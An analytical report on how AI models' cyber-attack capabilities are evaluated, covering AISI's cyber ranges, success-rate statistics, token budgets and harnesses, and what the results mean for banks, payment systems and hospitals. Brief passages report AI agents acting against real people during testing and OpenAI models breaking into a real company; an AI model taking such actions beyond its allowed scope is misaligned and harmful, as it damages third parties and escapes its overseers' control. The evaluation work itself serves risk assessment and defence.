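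AISI reported that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that its estimates can change noticeably with later versions of the same model. This complicates any system of testing before release, because a government can test one version in good faith while customers end up with a more capable one.

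The Last Ones has a planted attack route from start to finish, so a model is searching for something that AISI knows is there. In that respect, the range still resembles a very long capture-the-flag task.

### Zero Energy

AISI designed its next major range without a planted route. It wanted to see whether models could find and exploit a way through a properly designed company network on their own, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

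Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest press account of its design. AISI again worked with SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture. The builders worked through the likely threats in advance. They split the network into separate corporate, management and research parts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, kept a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts and ran automated protection software. All this took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

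The models had to gain administrative control of the research part, and AISI gave them only that objective. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished; an unrelated infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

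GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines tended to cite GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The fair comparison for that time would be with a team of human attackers on the same network. Some coverage instead compared it with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares making a test with passing it.

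AISI seems to have found how the models succeeded more striking than how fast they did it. Both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It also said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the company's top level, for cybersecurity.

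The test had some large limitations, and they don't all point the same way.

The most important limitation is probably a configuration error that let the models reach the network's internal systems without first breaking in. The models still had no login details, but AISI considers that they effectively started with a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that they can take over a network from inside, but weak evidence that they can get in from outside. That is only partly reassuring, because real intruders often get a foothold by tricking an employee. The next version of AISI's test will cover the two starting points separately.

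The test also had no human defenders. Protection software ran by itself, and no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. Fifteen hours is a long time to be active on a large bank's network without being noticed, because the bank has staff watching for intruders. A small rural hospital may well have nobody watching at three in the morning. The test did not measure how often the models would have been caught in either place.

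Other caveats are more technical. AISI had turned off one set of built-in Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. CBEST, the British programme that tests banks, repeatedly finds weak patch management, so a network that is a couple of months behind on updates may be realistic.

Zero Energy, the simulated company, was small and kept everything on its own premises, with no cloud services, real users or ageing equipment. AISI called such a network "unusual today". Compared with a typical hospital's network, Zero Energy's probably has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate, and it is hard to say which difference matters more.

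Lack of internet access also held the models back. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests after its agents acted against real people, and resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter internet controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Zorz writes that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the model could all have improved the results. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy gives no direct figure for this uplift.

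### How much can ten or twelve runs show?

A model can behave differently each time, so a success rate measured over ten runs is only an estimate. If AISI ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones a thousand times, the rate might be quite different from 3 in 10.

A 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a success rate measured over a small number of runs. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error for a true rate p over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, this rule gives an interval from roughly 11% to 60%. At the upper end, a true rate of 60% would have a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 15.5 percentage points. The observed rate of 30% is just within 1.96 times that distance, which is slightly more than 30 points.

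Twelve successes in 12 runs give a much more precise estimate of the model's success rate. When every run succeeds, the lower limit of the 95% Wilson interval is n/(n + 1.96²), which for 12 runs is 12/15.84, or about 76%.

| Model | Range | Complete successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April report | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
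| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The increase from 3 to 6 successes in the ten runs on The Last Ones is not enough by itself to establish that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time. The newer version probably was better, since it also completed a second range that the earlier version had not.

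The width of the interval may not matter much in practice. Even at the low end, an 11% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts without being caught or locked out has about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. A poorly monitored target is therefore at risk whether the rate is 11% or 60%. The difference would matter a great deal where a failed attempt raises the alarm.

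These intervals measure only the variation between repeated runs on a single network. They don't cover the biggest uncertainty, which is whether the range resembles the network that someone cares about. AISI could run GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy another thousand times and know its success rate there to within a few percentage points, without learning anything new about hospitals. Five runs on each of twenty networks would be more informative about a sector, but would cost far more to set up.

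### The token budget

The token budget is the amount of text that a model may read and write during a test, including its reasoning. A model that runs out of tokens fails, even if it was about to succeed.

The number of tokens a model can use affects its score a great deal. AISI and Irregular found in a joint study that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) plotted success against tokens used. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million.

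McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as levelling off only if it gained less than one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling. A model classed as "still improving" could therefore be improving very slowly. Two models levelled off on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, stopped at a low score, presumably because more time did not help with steps it could not do. The newer version of Mythos Preview stopped near the top.

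Folkerts and colleagues had earlier compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on AISI's ranges. They found that performance rose log-linearly with computing effort, with no sign of a plateau. Each tenfold increase in effort produced roughly the same amount of extra progress, so going from 1 million tokens to 10 million helped about as much as going from 10 million to 100 million.

Newer models tend to make better use of a large token budget. On the capture-the-flag tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that later models solved more tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens on those they solved. A test with a small fixed budget can hide some of this improvement and is likely to understate the newest models' ability most. The researchers recommend publishing the whole curve of success against tokens, along with the rules of the test, instead of a single score.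 The curve would also help readers assess particular attackers, because its low end shows what someone with little money could do and its high end shows what a well-funded group could do.

That distinction may matter less than it seems to, because large token budgets are no longer expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that rate, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed on The Last Ones would cost about $230. Almost any criminal can afford that, so a tester who sets a much smaller budget to save money is modelling an attacker who gives up unusually early.

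The same reasoning applies to failures. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but Thesis9 reports AISI's warning that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The failure therefore doesn't show that a hospital is safe from attackers who have only the older model.

### The harness

A harness is the software that connects the model to tools, records what has happened and prompts the model to continue when it stalls. The model makes the decisions, but a good harness can keep it from losing the plan halfway through.

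For its Cyber Weapon Index, Booz Allen tested nine American and nine Chinese models without any supporting software, to see what each could do alone. Half of the score came from finding flaws in software without seeing its source code. The other half measured how far the model got through an intrusion into a defended network, based on network and security logs rather than the models' own accounts. Claude Mythos scored highest with 80 points, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46. Only Mythos managed the hardest version of the intrusion, in which the model started without a stolen password.

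Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, with 13 points. Booz Allen then gave it an attack harness, and it rivalled Mythos.

If good software can bring a low-ranked model close to the top ones, ranking models without such software is a poor guide to danger, because attackers will use it. Restricting only the top few models would also be less effective, since criminals denied access to Mythos could do nearly as well with good software and a model near the bottom of the table. Booz Allen concluded that tests should assess the whole system rather than the model.

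This result warrants a little caution, because "rivalled" is not a score and one model's improvement doesn't show that the other low-ranked models would gain as much. Booz Allen had not tested Chinese or openly downloadable models with a harness tuned for them, although it said its results strongly suggested that fully capable combinations already exist. It also published the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, as The Next Web notes, so it has a commercial reason to make them sound imminent. Still, the general point doesn't depend on Booz Allen, since AISI also expects better supporting software to raise its own results.

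The firm also found that one model refused a task on the grounds that it had no credentials, while a version of it tuned for security work carried out the same task. Some of the gaps in the table could therefore reflect willingness rather than ability. Testing with safeguards off, as AISI did on Zero Energy, reduces this problem.

Testers who want to estimate the worst case have to build or borrow a good harness and keep improving it, while those who want to compare models fairly should use the same harness for all of them. These aims conflict somewhat, because a harness that gets the most out of one model may suit another badly. A published score is hard to interpret without a description of the harness and the token budget.

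### Was Mythos overhyped?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to about 50 companies. Some critics dismissed this as publicity. Others pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and that its launch had not caused a catastrophe.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit development, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

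Part of the disagreement came from confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, so people who had seen its results were right about that version. Models were also scoring near the maximum on several of the benchmarks, so those tests could not have shown a large difference between the stronger version and GPT-5.5, even if there was one.

Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations use the model on their own software. But the programme also included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. Spending that much on looking for flaws will uncover more of them, and an older model might have found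 many of the same ones.

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, a very heavily checked piece of open-source software whose code other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at this than the earlier tools. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite human researchers. Both could easily be right, since the curl result shows only how much was left to find after earlier checks.

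Epoch AI concludes that the capabilities "aren't just 'hype'". The jump in exploit development looks real, while the gain in finding vulnerabilities may lie mainly in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. That seems a fair reading, but the index has the weaknesses of the tests it combines, several of which developers run on their own models. Its estimate that Mythos Preview is seven months ahead of the trend is also the middle of a wide interval. And because the index compares models with one another, it doesn't measure how vulnerable a particular organisation is. A company that takes a year to install a security fix would be in difficulty whether the model was three months ahead of the trend or thirteen.

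### How fast are the scores rising?

AISI tracks progress by estimating a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about 80% of tasks that would take an expert an hour, and a smaller share of longer ones.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from a factor of about 2.8 to nearly 6. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend by a wide margin.

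It is unclear how wide, because the tasks were too easy for those two models. If a model reliably completes the longest task in the set, its horizon is longer than that task, but the test can't show by how much. In May, AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI also cautioned then that its evidence did not show how the pace would change, when models would reach particular levels of capability or how they would perform "against defended enterprise systems".

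Zero Energy partly answers the question about defended systems, since the network was hardened, although nobody was guarding it. It is less useful for measuring the trend. AISI describes it as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference, so it has no obvious place on the graph. AISI says it has raised its forecasts repeatedly in 2026 and sees no sign of a slowdown. It plans to run other developers' models on Zero Energy, but so far it has reported results only for OpenAI's.

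## What threats to banks and payment systems are examined?

AISI's cyber ranges measure what a model can do to one company's network. Financial authorities worry that an attack could do wider damage by stopping people from paying each other or making them afraid to leave money in a bank. In July 2026 the ESRB and the Bank of England each published three scenarios for how AI might cause such damage. Neither cites a test on a simulated bank or payment system.

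### How an attack on one firm becomes everyone's problem

When someone pays by bank transfer, a payment system carries the instruction between the two banks. Clearing works out what each bank owes, and settlement moves the money. The organisations that do this for the whole market are called "financial market infrastructures". The ESRB regards them as particularly vulnerable to system-wide stress because they are hard to replace. For example, a bank that loses its settlement system may have nowhere else to settle.

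Banks also share ordinary suppliers, which makes them more likely to have outages at the same time. Testing a single bank can't reveal this risk. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given month. If the causes are independent, the chance that all ten have one in the same month is 0.01¹⁰, which is effectively zero. If every outage comes from one shared supplier with a 1% chance of failing, that chance is 1%. The average number of outages is the same in both cases. Real banks are somewhere in between, and supervisors only partly know where. EU rules require financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that the registers may miss suppliers' suppliers and open-source components, and some firms are exempt.

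Attacks can also undermine confidence in banks. A bank lends out most of what its customers deposit, so it can fail if too many of them try to withdraw their money at once. The ESRB thinks that repeated outages, even short ones, could make the system look fragile and prompt people to move their money elsewhere. An attack could therefore do a lot of damage without stealing anything. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's financial system, identifies the critical concern for stability as a larger "blast radius", meaning the amount of damage that a single breach can cause.

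Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), point out that a bank which finds a flaw in widely used software bears the cost of finding it, while every other user shares the benefit. Each bank will therefore tend to look for fewer flaws than would be best for the system. The bulletin uses this argument to justify coordinated scanning and information-sharing.

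Some of the danger exists even without an attacker. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) expects much more frequent patching in every scenario it considers, and with it more mistakes and outages. By May 22, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the people who maintain it. Many of the rest may be harmless or false, but someone has to check them. Aldasoro and colleagues report that the number of critical flaws published each day rose from about 10 in 2022–25 to almost 20 after April 1, 2026. They warn that this count doesn't measure AI's contribution alone, because growth in the software industry and in security research also affects it.

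### The ESRB's scenarios

In the ESRB's mildest scenario, criminals seeking money get hold of AI models and go after firms with weak security and easily moved assets. The models appear for sale on illicit markets, although buyers can't be sure that they are real frontier models. Most banks suffer only minor losses, but the authorities have to wind up or restructure one of them. Several crypto firms go bankrupt after thieves take or erase their data. Even small banks that weren't attacked then lose deposits to bigger banks, and rating agencies downgrade them, which makes borrowing more expensive.

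Its second scenario is about espionage. A few highly capable states get the best models through government contracts with AI companies and use them to break into large EU banks and financial authorities. Within three months they are well established in most of these institutions. Payments keep working, and the banks mostly dismiss oddities in their systems as noise. Central banks see more attacks but remain convinced that none has succeeded. Over the following years, foreign competitors use the stolen information to win business from their European rivals.

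The most severe scenario involves a state that wants to disrupt the financial system itself. It obtains a fully working model and uses it to gain footholds in payment, clearing and settlement systems. Intelligence agencies know about the model but wrongly expect it to be used against defence, energy and water. When the attackers fear that the model is about to leak, they launch a coordinated attack, spread false information to increase the panic, and leak the model themselves so that criminals can join in. Backup arrangements can't cope, and the damage is systemic. (The ESRB lists the attackers as states with second-tier cyber capabilities and then describes them as "a highly capable nation state", so it is unclear how much skill the scenario requires.)

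These scenarios show how harm could spread, but they don't include likelihoods, so a reader can't use them to decide how worried to be. The ESRB also says that the list isn't exhaustive and that the scenarios can overlap.

All three scenarios also assume that European institutions lack good access to comparable models, which helps explain why the attackers do well. The assumption was reasonable, because export controls had cut off European users when the ESRB was writing. But the scenarios can't show how much better access would help, because none of them includes it.

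### The Bank of England's scenarios

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, built its scenarios by varying three things that are hard to predict: how much further the models improve, how quickly malicious actors get them, and how quickly firms fix their weaknesses. Unlike the ESRB's scenarios, the resulting set includes one in which the defenders do well.

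In that best case, capabilities don't improve or spread quickly, and major firms and suppliers find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them at scale. The financial sector still has to patch constantly, and it comes to depend on a handful of AI companies for its defence, which could become a new weakness.

In the middle case, the large firms defend themselves well but smaller shared suppliers don't. A compromise or precautionary shutdown of one of those suppliers affects many institutions at once, and trouble in energy or telecommunications could do the same. This is perhaps the most useful of the six scenarios for a bank's managers, because the bank can do nearly everything right and still be unable to serve its customers.

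In the worst case, the models keep improving quickly, and either they leak or openly downloadable models rival them. Firms fall behind, and their backlog of known but unfixed flaws grows. Attackers exploit the same flaws at several firms and suppliers. Suppliers can't help all their clients at once, and disruption spreads through payments, trading, clearing and settlement.

The table lists each scenario's assumptions. The last column is an inference about what a test would have to measure to make the scenario look more or less likely.

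| Scenario | Attackers' access to models | Defenders' speed | What a test would have to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB: trust in smaller institutions erodes | Criminals buy limited models illicitly | No coordinated EU response, though most banks absorb their losses | Theft from weakly defended firms |
| ESRB: espionage | A few capable states have the best models | Too slow to detect or remove intruders | Staying hidden for months |
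| ESRB: core infrastructure fails | One state has a full model, then leaks it | No system for sharing warnings, and backups fail | Disrupting several infrastructures at once |
| Bank of England: best case | Capabilities spread slowly | Faster than the attackers | How quickly firms fix flaws |
| Bank of England: middle case | Models improve but can't reliably beat good defences alone | Fast at large firms, uneven elsewhere | What happens when a shared supplier fails |
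| Bank of England: worst case | Rapid, through leaks or open models | Too slow, with a growing backlog | Whether one flaw works at many firms |

AISI's ranges best match the first row, where much of the criminals' work is breaking into a poorly monitored company network, but they are of little help with the other five. For some of those five, no model test could be enough, because the risk depends on how fast a bank's staff can install a fix or how many firms use the same supplier.

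The Bank of England reported in the November edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI agents and open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) had both grown more sophisticated since July, and that cyber risk had become a more prominent threat to financial stability. Those changes make two of the committee's three uncertainties look worse. In July the committee cited evidence that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If this still holds, criminals could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027 and remove any safeguards it had.

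### What an attack costs, and where the evidence comes from

Aldasoro and colleagues say hacking suits AI models well because an attack follows fairly standard steps and the computer under attack gives immediate feedback on whether each step worked. The same is true of much defensive work, so they don't think attackers will necessarily benefit most. But they think defence costs more, because a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in.

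They also estimate that a full attack takes about 100 million tokens. In mid-2026, that would have cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much on other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 on cheap ones such as DeepSeek.

These are prices per attempt, and the cheap models may well fail. A success costs roughly the price of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones in April, so a complete takeover would have cost about $17,000 to $33,000 if each attempt used the full amount. That is still tiny compared with what a bank robbery could bring in. GPT-6.2 Astra later took over the much harder Zero Energy every time, at a small fraction of Mythos Preview's cost.

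In July the Bank of England thought the cost of running frontier models at scale might be holding back attackers with little money. Cost is now mostly no longer an obstacle, at least for attackers who can get access to such a model and past its safeguards.

International bodies have repeated the warnings. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), gave his August 2026 warning in a letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. According to the FSB's summary (2026), he asked governments to prioritise the safe and responsible release of models, and asked financial firms to make sure that they and their common suppliers could recover from an attack. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes him as writing that the risks "will not respect national borders".

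The letter matters because of who received it, but it adds little evidence about the size of the risk. It warns that AI may change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk, a phrase already used in the Bank's July report and in a letter Bailey sent to Parliament that month. The FSB has limited means to act on the warning, because it promotes common policies among financial authorities and has no authority over AI developers. It says only that it is considering what it can do within its mandate.

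The underlying measurements also overlap. Like the ESRB, Aldasoro and colleagues rely on AISI's results on The Last Ones, and they add AISI's capture-the-flag scores. The Bank of England uses AISI's results too, along with work by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR's figures are for software tasks in general. Several financial authorities agree that AI has become a serious threat to banks. That inference may be good, but their agreement adds little support for it because they largely draw it from one institute's tests.

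### Does December change the July caveat?

The Financial Policy Committee wrote that AISI's tests had not shown by July that models could carry out "fully autonomous, reliable, undetected attacks against well-defended real-world targets". Bailey (2026) gave the same caveat in his letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, repeated it to its members and took it as a reason to concentrate on basic security.

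Zero Energy removes some of those qualifications. GPT-6.2 Astra beat a hardened network every time without human help, so on that network, at least, it was autonomous and reliable by any ordinary standard. In July, a bank could have assumed that good network design would probably stop a model acting alone, but it would be unwise to count on that now.

Nobody was monitoring the range, so the results don't show whether the models could avoid detection. The models also started with a foothold, so the December results are little evidence of whether they could break in from outside. Zero Energy was still a simulation. OpenAI's models did break into a real company, Hugging Face, in July, but an AI company's systems differ from those of a payment operator with staff monitoring them all night.

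The results matter most for the Bank's middle scenario, which assumes that models still can't carry out reliable, fully autonomous attacks on well-defended targets at scale. That may still be true for a bank with a good security team, but it now looks doubtful for a small lender or supplier that relies on well-configured software and has nobody watching at night. Such suppliers are already the weak point in that scenario, so it could turn out worse than the committee described. The committee has not yet responded publicly to AISI's results, which came out five days after its November report.

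The ESRB's espionage scenario is still mostly untested. Its attackers have to stay hidden for months from defenders who are looking for them, and tests on an unmonitored cyber range can't show whether a model could do that.

### Testing the bank instead of the model

Financial regulators already run tests that measure detection. In a threat-led penetration test, hired specialists attack a real firm the way its most likely enemies would. CBEST, one such test, starts by identifying the services that matter most to the economy. An intelligence company then works out who might want to attack them and how those groups operate. Testers imitate the groups against the firm's live systems, under controls meant to prevent real damage. Only a few people at the firm know about the test, so the security staff have to notice and respond as they would to a real attack.

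The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks adopted a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018 as optional guidance for countries. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for the most important financial firms. These firms must normally test critical functions on live systems at least every three years. The detailed rules require an active attack phase of at least 12 weeks.

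Threat-led tests are better than AISI's at capturing the effects of real staff, old equipment, outside suppliers and the shortcuts a firm has taken over the years. But each test covers one firm, takes months and produces mostly confidential results. The outcome also depends on what the human testers can do, so a firm might pass because its defences are good or because a handful of people had only 12 weeks to test them.

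At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete would double more than seven times in the three years between compulsory tests. So the attackers imitated in one test would be a poor guide to those the firm faced by the next.

A few public proposals aim to bring the two kinds of testing closer together. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England is updating CBEST to reflect attackers' changing capabilities, but doesn't say whether a frontier model will play the attacker or human testers will just be told to work faster. Aldasoro and colleagues make a more ambitious suggestion, that operators of systemic infrastructures, such as payment systems, "could be encouraged to participate in pretesting of new AI models". The public tests lack people who know how a payment system fails, and this would involve them while testers design the exercise.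 But the suggestion takes up one sentence of the bulletin, which doesn't say who would run the tests, what the operators would contribute or who would see the results.

Testing on a live bank would risk repeating July's incidents. It would probably be more sensible to build a realistic simulated bank, using what regulators have learned from years of CBEST tests, and have security staff defend it. Some of the necessary contacts already exist. Bailey told Parliament that the Bank of England draws on AISI's expertise, and AISI met with financial firms, regulators and the NCSC in May. Bailey also said that the Bank can't disclose what it knows about individual firms' defences, so a simulation built from that knowledge might have to stay secret too.

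Other exercises test the financial system as a whole. Bailey expects exercises such as the Bank's 2027 stress test to put more weight on several firms failing at once and on disruption through shared suppliers. Business Quarter reports that an industry group simulated the loss of a global cloud provider in October 2026, and that in December the authorities were due to practise coordinating their response to several simultaneous AI-related incidents. These exercises assume that an attack has succeeded, so they can show whether payments would recover but not whether a model could have stopped payments.

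### A test scored in dollars

One published test, Anthropic's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (December 2025), scored models by how much money they could have taken. A smart contract is a program that holds and moves digital money on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. A flaw in the program can let an outsider withdraw the money directly, so the potential loss is unusually easy to estimate.

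The researchers collected 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave each model a private copy of the blockchain as it was before the attack, so no real money was at risk, and valued whatever the model took at prices from the time of the attack. Together, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts (51%), taking about $550 million in simulated funds.

Many of those attacks were public before the models finished training, so some models' training data may have included accounts of them. The researchers therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers exploited after March 2025, which are a better measure of the models' skill. The models succeeded on 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million, or less than 1% of the headline total.

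In a further experiment, closer to what a criminal would face, the researchers gave two models 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running one of the models, GPT-5, on all the contracts cost $3,476, which would have left a profit of only $218 in late 2025. Prices have fallen and models have improved a great deal since, so this kind of theft would probably be much more profitable today.

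The money score is easier to understand than a count of completed steps, and it lets readers compare an attacker's costs with the takings. But a model's score can rise a thousandfold because its target held more money, without the model being any better at hacking. The average takings per successful exploit were about $2.7 million across the full set and about $1,850 on the new contracts. The old contracts, which the researchers had chosen because somebody had already robbed them, often held much more money. The simulated takings may also exceed what a thief could keep, since quickly selling a large amount of an obscure digital currency tends to lower its price.

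These figures should not be applied to banks. Smart contracts usually have public code and no staff, and their transfers are very hard to reverse, whereas a bank keeps much of its code private, checks large payments and can sometimes recover stolen money. The test is most relevant to the crypto firms in the ESRB's mildest scenario. It has little relevance to the most severe scenario, where the attackers may not steal anything. A test that counts only stolen money would record no loss if a settlement system stopped for a day.

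## What would testing for risk to hospitals involve?

Harm to patients matters most in an attack on a hospital, and it is harder to measure than stolen money. Testers would need to work out how a model's actions on a hospital's computer network would affect patient care. They can draw on a fair amount of evidence about these effects, because criminals have attacked hospitals for years with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays.

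### How a cyberattack reaches patients

Much of the harm comes from delay. When ransomware disables a hospital's records, doctors can't look up a patient's allergies, old scans or current medicines, and when it disables the laboratory's systems, blood results arrive hours late. The hospital switches to paper, cancels care that can wait and sends ambulances elsewhere, so some patients travel further and neighbouring hospitals fill up.

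*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 published studies and searched Reddit for accounts by patients and staff. It found 132 distinct harms in the studies and 184 on Reddit. People with a stroke, cardiac arrest or severe injury were at risk because even short delays in treatment can harm them. People with cancer or diabetes were at risk because they depend on digital systems for routine treatment and can get worse quickly without it. Some cancer patients were partway through radiotherapy when the hospital lost the record of the doses they had already received.

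These are counts of reported harms, so they don't show how many patients suffered each one, and nobody can check most of the accounts from Reddit. Official counts can miss harms, because some staff said fear of losing their jobs had discouraged them from reporting what went wrong.

Harm to patients can come to light slowly, so an early assessment of an attack can understate it. On June 3, 2024, an attack hit Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in London. By late September the two worst-affected hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, and they were still postponing a few each week, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). In November the local NHS reported 119 cases of harm, none of them serious. Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* reports that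 data Bloomberg obtained later included two severe cases. About a year after the attack, one of the trusts confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during it. A long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*.

The February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare did much of its damage by interrupting payments. The company processes insurance claims for a large part of the American health system. While its systems were down, hospitals had trouble getting paid and pharmacies had trouble checking patients' insurance, no matter how good their own security was.

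### How many patients die

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) gives the most thorough estimate of deaths. It matched ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. An earlier draft (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals.

An attacked hospital turns some patients away, so the people who arrive during an attack may differ from those who came before. The researchers therefore concentrated on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. These patients tend to be sicker than average, because people with minor problems have often gone home. To correct for this, the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted one difference from the other:

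effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Here A is the death rate at attacked hospitals and C is the rate at comparison hospitals. The subscript 1 marks patients in hospital when the attack began, and 0 marks patients admitted in the previous five weeks whose stay had already ended.

By this measure, attacks raised the in-hospital death rate by 1.27 percentage points relative to one comparison group and 1.40 relative to another. The average rate was about 3.7%, so the relative increase was 34% to 38%. That is roughly one extra death for every 70 to 80 Medicare patients in hospital when an attack began. Straw and colleagues cite a total of 69 to 76 deaths from the study, or about one a month.

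The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The standard errors in Neprash and colleagues' appendix imply a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 2.1 points around the lower estimate. Without the two largest attacks, that estimate falls to 1.15 points and is only weakly significant. The draft put the estimate at 0.77 points and found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The 30-day measure may be too noisy, or some patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after going home.

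On the other hand, the total leaves out most people under 65, as well as older people with private Medicare plans. It also leaves out anyone who died because an ambulance had to drive past the nearest hospital.

The evidence on neighbouring hospitals is mixed. The draft found that they absorbed most of the displaced patients, and the published study found no significant rise in deaths among patients already admitted there. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, looked more closely at one month-long attack in San Diego. They compared two nearby emergency departments, which belonged to a different hospital group, in the four weeks before, during and after it:

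| Measure at the neighbouring departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space, minutes | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Stroke patients did not wait longer for a scan despite the crowding. The study had no comparison region, and daily visits stayed fairly high after the attack, so part of the increase may have had other causes.

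Straw and colleagues also cite a study of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital and who were taken to hospitals near an attacked one. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The 4.5% figure could easily rest on very few patients, since one survivor in 22 would produce it. The result doesn't contradict the finding of no extra deaths at nearby hospitals, which covered only patients already in a bed there.

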